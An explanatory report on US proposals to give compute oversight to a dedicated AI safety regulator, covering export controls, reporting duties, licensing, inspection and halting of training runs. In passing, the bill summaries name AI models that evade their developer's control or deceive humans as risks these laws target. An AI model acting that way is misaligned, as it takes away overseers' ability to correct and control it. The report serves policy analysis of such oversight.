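# Proposals to give compute oversight to a dedicated AI safety regulator

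## Compute oversight and the agencies that hold it today

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centers that supply it. Compute oversight is a government's power to license, inspect, restrict or stop large uses of those chips, and to require reports on them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds most of the existing authority. BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that administers controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. Its officials decide which chips may leave the country and who may have them, but they have much less control over what American companies do with chips at home. Several proposals would give authority over the largest AI projects to a dedicated regulator, a civilian body that Congress would make responsible mainly for AI safety.

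### Training runs and how to measure them

A company builds an AI model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. This process is called a training run, and a large one can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, so engineers measure a run's size by the total number of these operations.

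A rule of thumb estimates, before training starts, how many operations it takes to train a model that processes text: C ≈ 6 × N × D. Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 10^26 operations.

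The same total can be calculated from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip though no longer the fastest, can perform close to 10^15 operations a second at a common level of precision. In a real run it might reach 40 percent of that, because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations.

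A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. American lawmakers have mostly settled on 10^26, which appears in a 2023 executive order and in California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 for its stricter duties. Compute thresholds are attractive because they can be applied before training starts. A company has to reserve its chips and plan its run in advance, so it already knows whether it will cross the threshold, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. The drawback is that compute is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, a run below a fixed threshold can produce a model that would have needed a run above it a year or two earlier.

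### Why regulators look to the chips

Besides chips, an AI developer needs data and algorithms. Both are information. Anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost, and the copy leaves no gap where the original was. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four respects in which chips differ:

- Large-scale training is detectable, since it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power.
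- Chips are excludable: a government can keep a physical object out of someone's hands far more easily than it can withhold an algorithm or a trained model.
- Computing power is quantifiable, so a company can report it and someone else can verify the report.
- The supply chain is concentrated. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

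Together, these properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence who can develop it, neither of which it could otherwise do.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that to rule out hidden and dangerous development, a government must account for nearly all AI chips and verify that they are being used for something else. A registry of chip locations would therefore not be enough, and one that missed a tenth of the chips might miss those used for dangerous development. The paper also acknowledges that developers could one day turn to other kinds of hardware, which would weaken any scheme that relies on today's chips. For now, the case for starting with chips seems sound to most people who work on the problem, and the harder dispute is over who should oversee them.

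### Five powers

"Compute oversight" covers several different kinds of authority, and a body can hold one without the others. Five matter here:

1. To require reports. A company must tell the government what it is training, on how many chips, and with what results in safety tests.
2. To license training. A company needs permission before it starts a run above a threshold. (A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids.)
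3. To control exports. A seller needs permission to send chips to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses.
4. To inspect sites. Officials may enter a data center, examine its hardware and records, and check whether the company's reports are true.
5. To stop a run. An official can order a company to halt training that is already under way.

The powers to license, inspect and halt work depend on each other. A licence with conditions achieves little if nobody can inspect for compliance, and an inspector who finds a violation needs some way to halt the work.

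The kind of law behind a power also matters. A statute is a law that Congress enacts, and only Congress can repeal it. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a statute. An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies, and the next president can revoke it on the first day in office.

### Exports: BIS and its reviewers

Export control is the only one of the five powers that a federal agency exercises fully, and it rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the act authorizes the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and lets the government keep a list of foreign persons and uses that threaten national security. A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is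 a change of user or use within a single foreign country. All three involve items that are leaving the United States or are already abroad, so a company does not ordinarily need an export licence to train a model in Texas on chips that stay there.

A company that wants to ship controlled chips applies to BIS for a licence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review the application and can recommend conditions, and BIS issues the licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS did not give the reviewers ready access to all the relevant information, which sits in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials at the reviewing agencies also told the auditors that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its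 standard terms. Commerce accepted the recommendations to fix both problems, then told GAO in December 2025 that it planned no further response.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has wide discretion over how strictly it reviews licence applications. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau. BIS can also tighten controls on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, a notice that it now needs a licence for a stated export. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025.

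The newest control is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. (It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the official term.) Under the older controls, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them over the internet from a data center in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a foreign data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator also needs a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also adds a licence requirement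 for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the regulation, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centers. This unit measures a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, whereas 10^26 is a total number of operations. An H100 comes to about 15,800 units, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them. On the assumptions used above, a cluster of that size would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The capacity threshold therefore covers far smaller facilities than the usual threshold on training runs, and it applies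 whether or not anyone is training a model there.

With this rule, BIS has moved partway from watching shipments to watching how people use chips, which is close to the role proposed for a dedicated regulator. But it watches use only abroad, and mainly according to where the customer comes from, whereas a safety regulator would presumably care at least as much about the model.

Even within export control, formal authority does not reliably show who decides. Treasury is not one of the three reviewing departments, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about Commerce.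 According to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), he said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favored adding Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, to an export control list, but that Commerce was in charge of the matter. His account is one side of a dispute between departments, but the two episodes suggest that Commerce could hold out against four other agencies on a single listing, and that the White House could have another department write Commerce's rule for it.

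### Reports: a duty that came and went

For a little over a year, the federal government had a reporting requirement for domestic training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to direct the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report their safety-test results and their largest computing clusters. BIS proposed a regulation in September 2024 to put the reports on a regular schedule but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the requirement. A 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among the president's achievements.

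No general federal reporting duty for domestic training runs has replaced it. Some reporting remains under export controls. Under the November rule, companies with American headquarters can receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transactions.

### Licensing, inspection and halting: no federal holder

No federal agency licenses the training of AI models in the United States. The closest equivalent is a formally voluntary review of finished or nearly finished models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) created a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the Defense Department's signals-intelligence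 agency, decides which models qualify using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The amount of compute used to train a model is not a criterion. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models.

HSF Kramer questions how optional the review is in practice, because Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and describes a proposed requirement of government approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. In either case, the pressure applies to a model's release, and a company still needs no permission to start a training run of 10^27 operations.

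BIS agents visit some foreign buyers to check that controlled goods are where they should be, but no federal inspector has a general right to enter a U.S. data center and find out what its chips are training. Companies have instead made voluntary pledges. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and although they may learn a good deal, they cannot compel a company to give them access.

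No federal agency has standing authority to order a halt to domestic training on safety grounds. CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models, cannot order one, and neither can the National Security Agency under the June order. A company that saw alarming behavior during training could choose to stop, but if it continued, the government would have to use some other law to intervene.

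### The open question

The administration is still working out its position. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October 2026 and had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, one of whose three subjects is the control and accountability of models. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force.

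Three measures in Congress would place a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a fourth, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Most of the authority these measures would assign is new rather than transferred from an existing agency. Export control is the exception, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has the statute, the licensing staff and the dealings with chip makers. A new regulator would have to either take these over or work alongside BIS. Congress could leave the five powers where they are and add the missing ones to BIS, move them to a dedicated regulator, or divide them.

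## The proposals and whom each would put in charge

Lawmakers have been making proposals since 2023. The easiest to start from is the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a short April 2024 paper by Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, held in the AGORA policy database. It sets out duties for companies at the frontier of AI and, separately, four bodies that could enforce them. The duties are the same whichever body enforces them, so readers can compare the four directly. Most later proposals name the body in charge from the outset, and some give it a much smaller role.

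### One job, four candidates

The framework covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Anyone who sells or rents out large amounts of AI computing hardware would report large purchases or heavy use and vet customers, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify the overseer before starting a training run, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear misuse, and obtain a licence before release. The licences come in tiers, so a low-risk model could be released for anyone to download, while a riskier one could be restricted to vetted customers.

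The framework would require a company to tell the government before starting a training run, but the company would not have to wait for approval. Of the five powers described earlier, the framework grants only the power to require reports. Its release licence is separate from those five and applies to a finished model.

The senators gave a reason for each possible holder:

- **An interagency committee.** The model is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It would draw on specialists across the government and keep the departments talking to each other.
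- **The Commerce Department.** It already contains BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards.
- **The Energy Department.** It knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has "deep experience in handling restricted data, classified information, and national security issues."
- **A new agency.** Frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

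The senators did not rank these reasons, each of which is one or two sentences long. They are hard to weigh against each other because the reason for Energy is about skill, the one for Commerce is about offices that already exist, and the one for a new agency is about a gap in the law.

By December they had chosen the Commerce Department. They and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. It would have kept part of the interagency committee option by having eight named agencies, including BIS, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

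S. 5616 would have regulated hardware more extensively than most later proposals. It would have required chip sellers and cloud companies to collect a foreign customer's name, its owners and the place where it would use the product. Data centers with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second would have reported to the office. That capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, which could finish a 10^26-operation training run in roughly a month at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier.

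The bill replaced April's proposed licence for models with a veto. A developer would run a test that the office designed and submit the results. The under secretary could then review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its deployment if it posed insufficiently mitigated risks, subject to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Tests and reviews could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so the office could not have acted on a model that evaded its developer's control unless the evasion also created one of those risks. The bill expired with the 118th Congress on January 3, 2025.

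### A new agency

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent oversight body. Under their one-page framework, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with the body for a licence, and the body would have authority to audit applicants. The framework set no compute threshold. It listed export controls on chips and models separately, as a tool for Congress to use against rival states, and did not assign them to the new body.

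ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has the most complete plan for a compute regulator. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would take the government's AI safety institute, since renamed CAISI, out of the Commerce Department and turn it into an independent commission with members from both parties. The commission would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 operations. A cloud company or data center would need another to operate above 10^17 operations per second, and would have to track its hardware and check its customers. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model. A board within the commission would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model to be shut down.

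The data-center figure is very low, equivalent to about 100 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster that size would need nearly eight years to complete even a 10^25 run. The purpose is presumably to see where chips are concentrated and who rents them, since a developer could spread its work across many providers. The low figure would also bring many ordinary computing businesses under a regulator created for a handful of AI companies.

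ControlAI is flexible about where in government the regulator should sit. In a footnote, it acknowledges "a wide range of costs and benefits" to leaving Commerce and accepts that Congress might keep the regulator there, put it in Energy or Homeland Security, or create a committee like CFIUS. It rejects only the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

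Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would put a new cabinet department in charge. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw the development of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until the department is running and has written its rules, according to their summary of the bill. Companies would then have to file plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A person who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

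This bill governs training, though mostly by prohibition. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, or could easily be modified to do, so the department could not be sure before training whether the bill covered a planned model. The department would monitor systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. On chips, the sponsors' summary mentions export controls only as one of the policies the United States should pursue to stop superintelligence abroad. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said a more measured approach was needed.

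### Energy

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would put a different body in charge than their earlier proposal did. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces). Deploying such a model without complying would be illegal, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

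The bill requires companies to cooperate with testing, but a company that did so could still release a model with worrying results. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing procedures and continuous monitoring of hardware use, computing inputs and cloud deployments. Congress would have to pass another law for that oversight to take effect. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

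The argument for putting the Energy Department in charge is much the same as the one the four senators gave in 2024. The department runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long done national-security research. Biometric Update expects civil-liberties advocates and industry to object to an energy agency having the power to keep products off the market. Daniel Ho of Stanford University worries instead that testing before deployment is "not enough" without a system for reporting what goes wrong afterwards. The bill provides for annual updates to Congress but not for standing incident reports.

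### Commerce

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. An earlier draft would have relied on CAISI, formally establishing it within Commerce under a director appointed by the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*.

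The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, and the duties accumulate:

- Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the under secretary of serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement of its identity and owners and paid a fee.
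- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must hire a private verification organization to assess it at least every six months.

The under secretary doesn't approve or reject anything, so the statement isn't a licence to train, though it sounds like one. The bill's licences go to the verifiers.

Its main power over training is in section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend developing a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or evading its developer's control. A provisional order could last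 up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes the under secretary's power to write rules as "narrow". Section 8 is similarly narrow about who may act and why, though it is broad in what it lets them stop. If the bill were law and Commerce repeated its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, citing imminent catastrophic risk, the company could ask a court to declare the action unenforceable.

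The bill has no provisions on chips. It doesn't require data centers or cloud companies to file reports, so the under secretary would learn of a training run only from its developer.

A critic on the forum LessWrong points out in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that a single line of the definitions creates the under secretary on whom all this depends. S. 5616 had devoted several pages to its equivalent. In November 2026 Trahan put forward a revision with an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which appears to address that complaint.

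### The National Security Agency, and no one in particular

Sen. Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The NSA could advise a company on fixes but could not require them, and the company could release the model even if the NSA had not finished its review. A board based at NIST would decide which models the bill covers by testing what they can do, so the bill has no compute threshold. A company that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

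A second bill in Warner's package, S. 5054, bears on compute indirectly. It would require data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more to disclose their water and electricity use to the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the figures. Twenty-five megawatts can run somewhat under 20,000 H100s, including their servers and cooling. The figures would serve as a rough public list of places where a very large training run could happen, but they would not cover the chips at each site or what they were used for.

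The SAFE AI Act exists as an outline, which does not specify who would be in charge. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a detailed plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also leaves this open. Under ARI's plan, the examining could be done by one body with the special hiring powers of a national laboratory, or by several agencies led by the Commerce Department.

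### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would put CAISI in charge of mandatory pre-release evaluations of the most capable models, once the center has the staff to do them. CAISI would recommend fixes but would not "approve or block deployments." If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

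That last provision drew the sharpest outside criticism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", so it would have no real force until the center could keep pace with every frontier release. The institute also questions OpenAI's reliance on private assessors, who would have to develop their profession from scratch. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent.

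Anthropic has published two rather different plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed government power to block risky training runs, outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs. He also wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

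A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage on overriding state laws.

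The court test determines who is harmed by delay. Under Anthropic's leaked text, the government has to win in court first, and the model stays available while the judge decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company has to stop first and may wait weeks for a judge. ARI's proposal falls between the two, with an emergency order that takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. A 72-hour pause would do little harm to a training run that the company could resume from a saved copy, while several weeks of litigation before any order would do great harm if a model really was helping someone build a weapon.

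### An outside standard

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists six minimum conditions for any federal law. Developers must not set the safety standards alone. The standards must be mandatory, with the government as final authority. Models must pass a substantive evaluation before public release. The law must include a clear procedure for restricting or pausing deployment in serious cases. An independent party must verify compliance, and at first this must be the government, since no private market for the work exists yet. Any override of state law must be narrow and depend on the other five conditions.

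The FRONTIER Act does fairly well because it has federal minimum requirements and an emergency procedure. But it relies on private verifiers from the beginning, and no model has to pass any check before release unless the government issues an emergency order. It would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three broad areas, including audits and incident reports. Warner's bill and OpenAI's blueprint fail the fourth condition because neither lets the government restrict a release.

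But ARI's list is incomplete as a standard for compute oversight, because all six conditions concern developers and their models. A law could meet all six and still leave the government not knowing how many chips the country has or who is using them.

### Training, chips or release

"Licensing" in these proposals can mean permission to start a training run, release a model or work as an auditor. The table shows how each proposal would handle the five powers: reports, training licences, export controls, inspection and halting a run.

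| Proposal | Holder | Which of the five powers | Threshold | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | New independent body | Reports; audits of companies seeking a licence | None | Outline only |
| Senate framework, April 2024 | Open among four | Reports, including on hardware; the licence is for release | 10^26 | Led to S. 5616 |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | New office in Commerce | Reports, including on data centers; veto over release | 10^26; data centers at 10^20 a second | Expired January 2025 |
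| ControlAI | New independent commission | Reports, training licence, halt; also a licence for data centers | 10^25; data centers at 10^17 a second | Advocacy proposal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New cabinet department | Reports; halt, through a pause and a ban; approval for release | Capabilities | Not law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy | Reports, on request; testing before release | 10^26 | Not law |
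| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | New under secretary in Commerce; the secretary for emergency orders | Reports; halt in an emergency | 10^26, with size tiers | Not law |
| Secure AI Act, S. 5061 | NSA, with NIST | Registration; access before release | Capabilities | Not law |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI | Reports; evaluation before release; stronger export controls | "Most capable" models | Company proposal |
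| ARI blueprint | One agency or several | Reports, inspection of developers, halt in an emergency | 10^26 and $100 million a year on training | Advocacy proposal |

Only ControlAI's plan would require permission to begin a training run. The Sanders–Casar bill, the FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint and Amodei's plan would each let the government stop or forbid training in some circumstances. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Warner's bill and OpenAI's evaluation rule apply when a company wants to release a model, so a developer that kept a dangerous system for its own use could largely avoid them. Fewer of the proposals address chips. The two Senate texts of 2024 and ControlAI's plan cover chips domestically, while the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework, OpenAI's blueprint and the Sanders–Casar bill support export controls. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls only for a plan to monitor hardware. None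 of the proposals in the table would take export licensing away from BIS.

The proposals also differ in how the thresholds could change. As training methods improve, a regulator would need to lower the threshold to keep equally capable models covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could only raise it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. ControlAI would leave the threshold to the regulator's board, and ARI would have the regulator review it on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

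Any bill that isn't law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for new language on keeping models contained and for a September markup, the committee session where members amend and vote on a bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). King & Spalding judged Warner's bills unlikely to pass in their current form this session. Reason reported in November that Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

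### The case for leaving compute where it is

Few people argue outright that BIS should keep control of compute. Those who lean that way mostly prefer to build on what exists. OpenAI comes closest to arguing for BIS control in its blueprint, which says that "many building blocks of a frontier safety framework already exist" and that "policymakers should be realistic about the challenges of building a new institution." It says new responsibilities "should be introduced incrementally", each with the people, money and legal authority to carry it out. It also describes leadership in compute as "also a frontier safety strategy." It would have the government strengthen export controls on chips and "close known loopholes", but it does not suggest that anyone else should run those controls.

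OpenAI would be one of the regulated companies, and a center that grows slowly and can't block a release suits it well. Its warning that staff and credibility are hard to build up is still fair. But OpenAI has CAISI in mind, which is already part of the Commerce Department, so the warning applies to expanding an existing body as well as to founding a new one.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Others want the existing agencies to work together better. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the director of national intelligence, who chairs the White House task force, and to the president's science office. They urged a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to the cyber threats that AI creates,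 according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Their proposal resembles the interagency committee of 2024 but lacks its legal powers.

The weak point of relying on BIS is that export law does not ordinarily cover domestic training. Letting BIS license training runs inside the country would therefore need a new law from Congress almost as much as creating a new commission would. Using the existing agency would still save the time it takes to hire people and set up an office, which could be considerable.

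## How a licence for a large training run would work

Of the proposals in the last section, only ControlAI's would require permission to start a training run, and ControlAI describes that licence in a few lines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a fuller path, in which a requirement to notify the government gradually becomes a requirement to get its approval. The closest existing example is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It doesn't license training, but developers must already notify the Commission of their largest models, often before training starts.

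### From forecast to halt

The procedure starts with a forecast of the run's total compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to make this estimate before the main run begins, and offer the formula C = N × L × H × U, where C is total compute, N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they actually reach. A chip seller knows N and H for the chips it sold. A cloud provider also knows L, and can roughly infer U from the power its machines draw. Only the developer knows all four in advance, and whether the chips are training one model or twenty. If the developer owns its data center, there is no cloud provider to check its figures against.

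A developer whose estimate exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 must then notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A licence application would need much more. ControlAI would ask for a plan to manage the risks, including procedures for shutting the system down. Belfield suggests a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators submit. It would cover the model's expected abilities, the project's security and the plans for testing.

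The regulator then has to review a model that doesn't exist yet. The best evidence is the developer's forecast, usually extrapolated from smaller models, and an outsider would struggle to check it without access to them. Security is easier to review because the buildings, networks and staff are already in place, though a cloud provider may hold part of the information. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organization RAND. In 2024 no company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, so a regulator that required it would have had to refuse every applicant.

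Private reviewers could do some of this work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers because they would draw on the industry's specialists, and the government would step in only if a catastrophic risk were imminent. Private verifiers make more sense for periodic audits than for permission to train, because a firm granting permission would in effect decide whether its own client's project could go ahead.

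Belfield proposes that a run should not happen if the regulator can't be assured that the risks are low enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that experts still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and that these properties are hardest to judge during training. A regulator would probably grant most licences with conditions, such as stopping the run at set points for tests.

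During the run, inspectors need to know whether the chips are being used as the licence allows. The developer has the training logs, and the cloud provider has records of chip use. Belfield proposes anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers, and describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor can check this without learning the content of the chip's work. Inspectors need deeper access to examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure, along with any other access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

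The last step is to halt the run. A developer can save its progress and stop, or a cloud provider can cut off the chips. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with it to continue, presumably including a cloud provider that had seen the order. The order would also cover any model made by modifying the named model's weights, unless it specified otherwise. A private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Willful violators could face up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill.

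A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Without that ability, a company could not reliably carry out an order to stop.

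### How much time the regulator has

At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision. At 40 percent of that peak, it performs 9 × 10^14 operations a second. The table also includes a cluster of 400,000 B200s, a plausible size for one of the largest sites.

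| Cluster | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 B200s | 1.3 days | 13 days | 129 days |
| 400,000 B200s | 7.7 hours | 3.2 days | 32 days |

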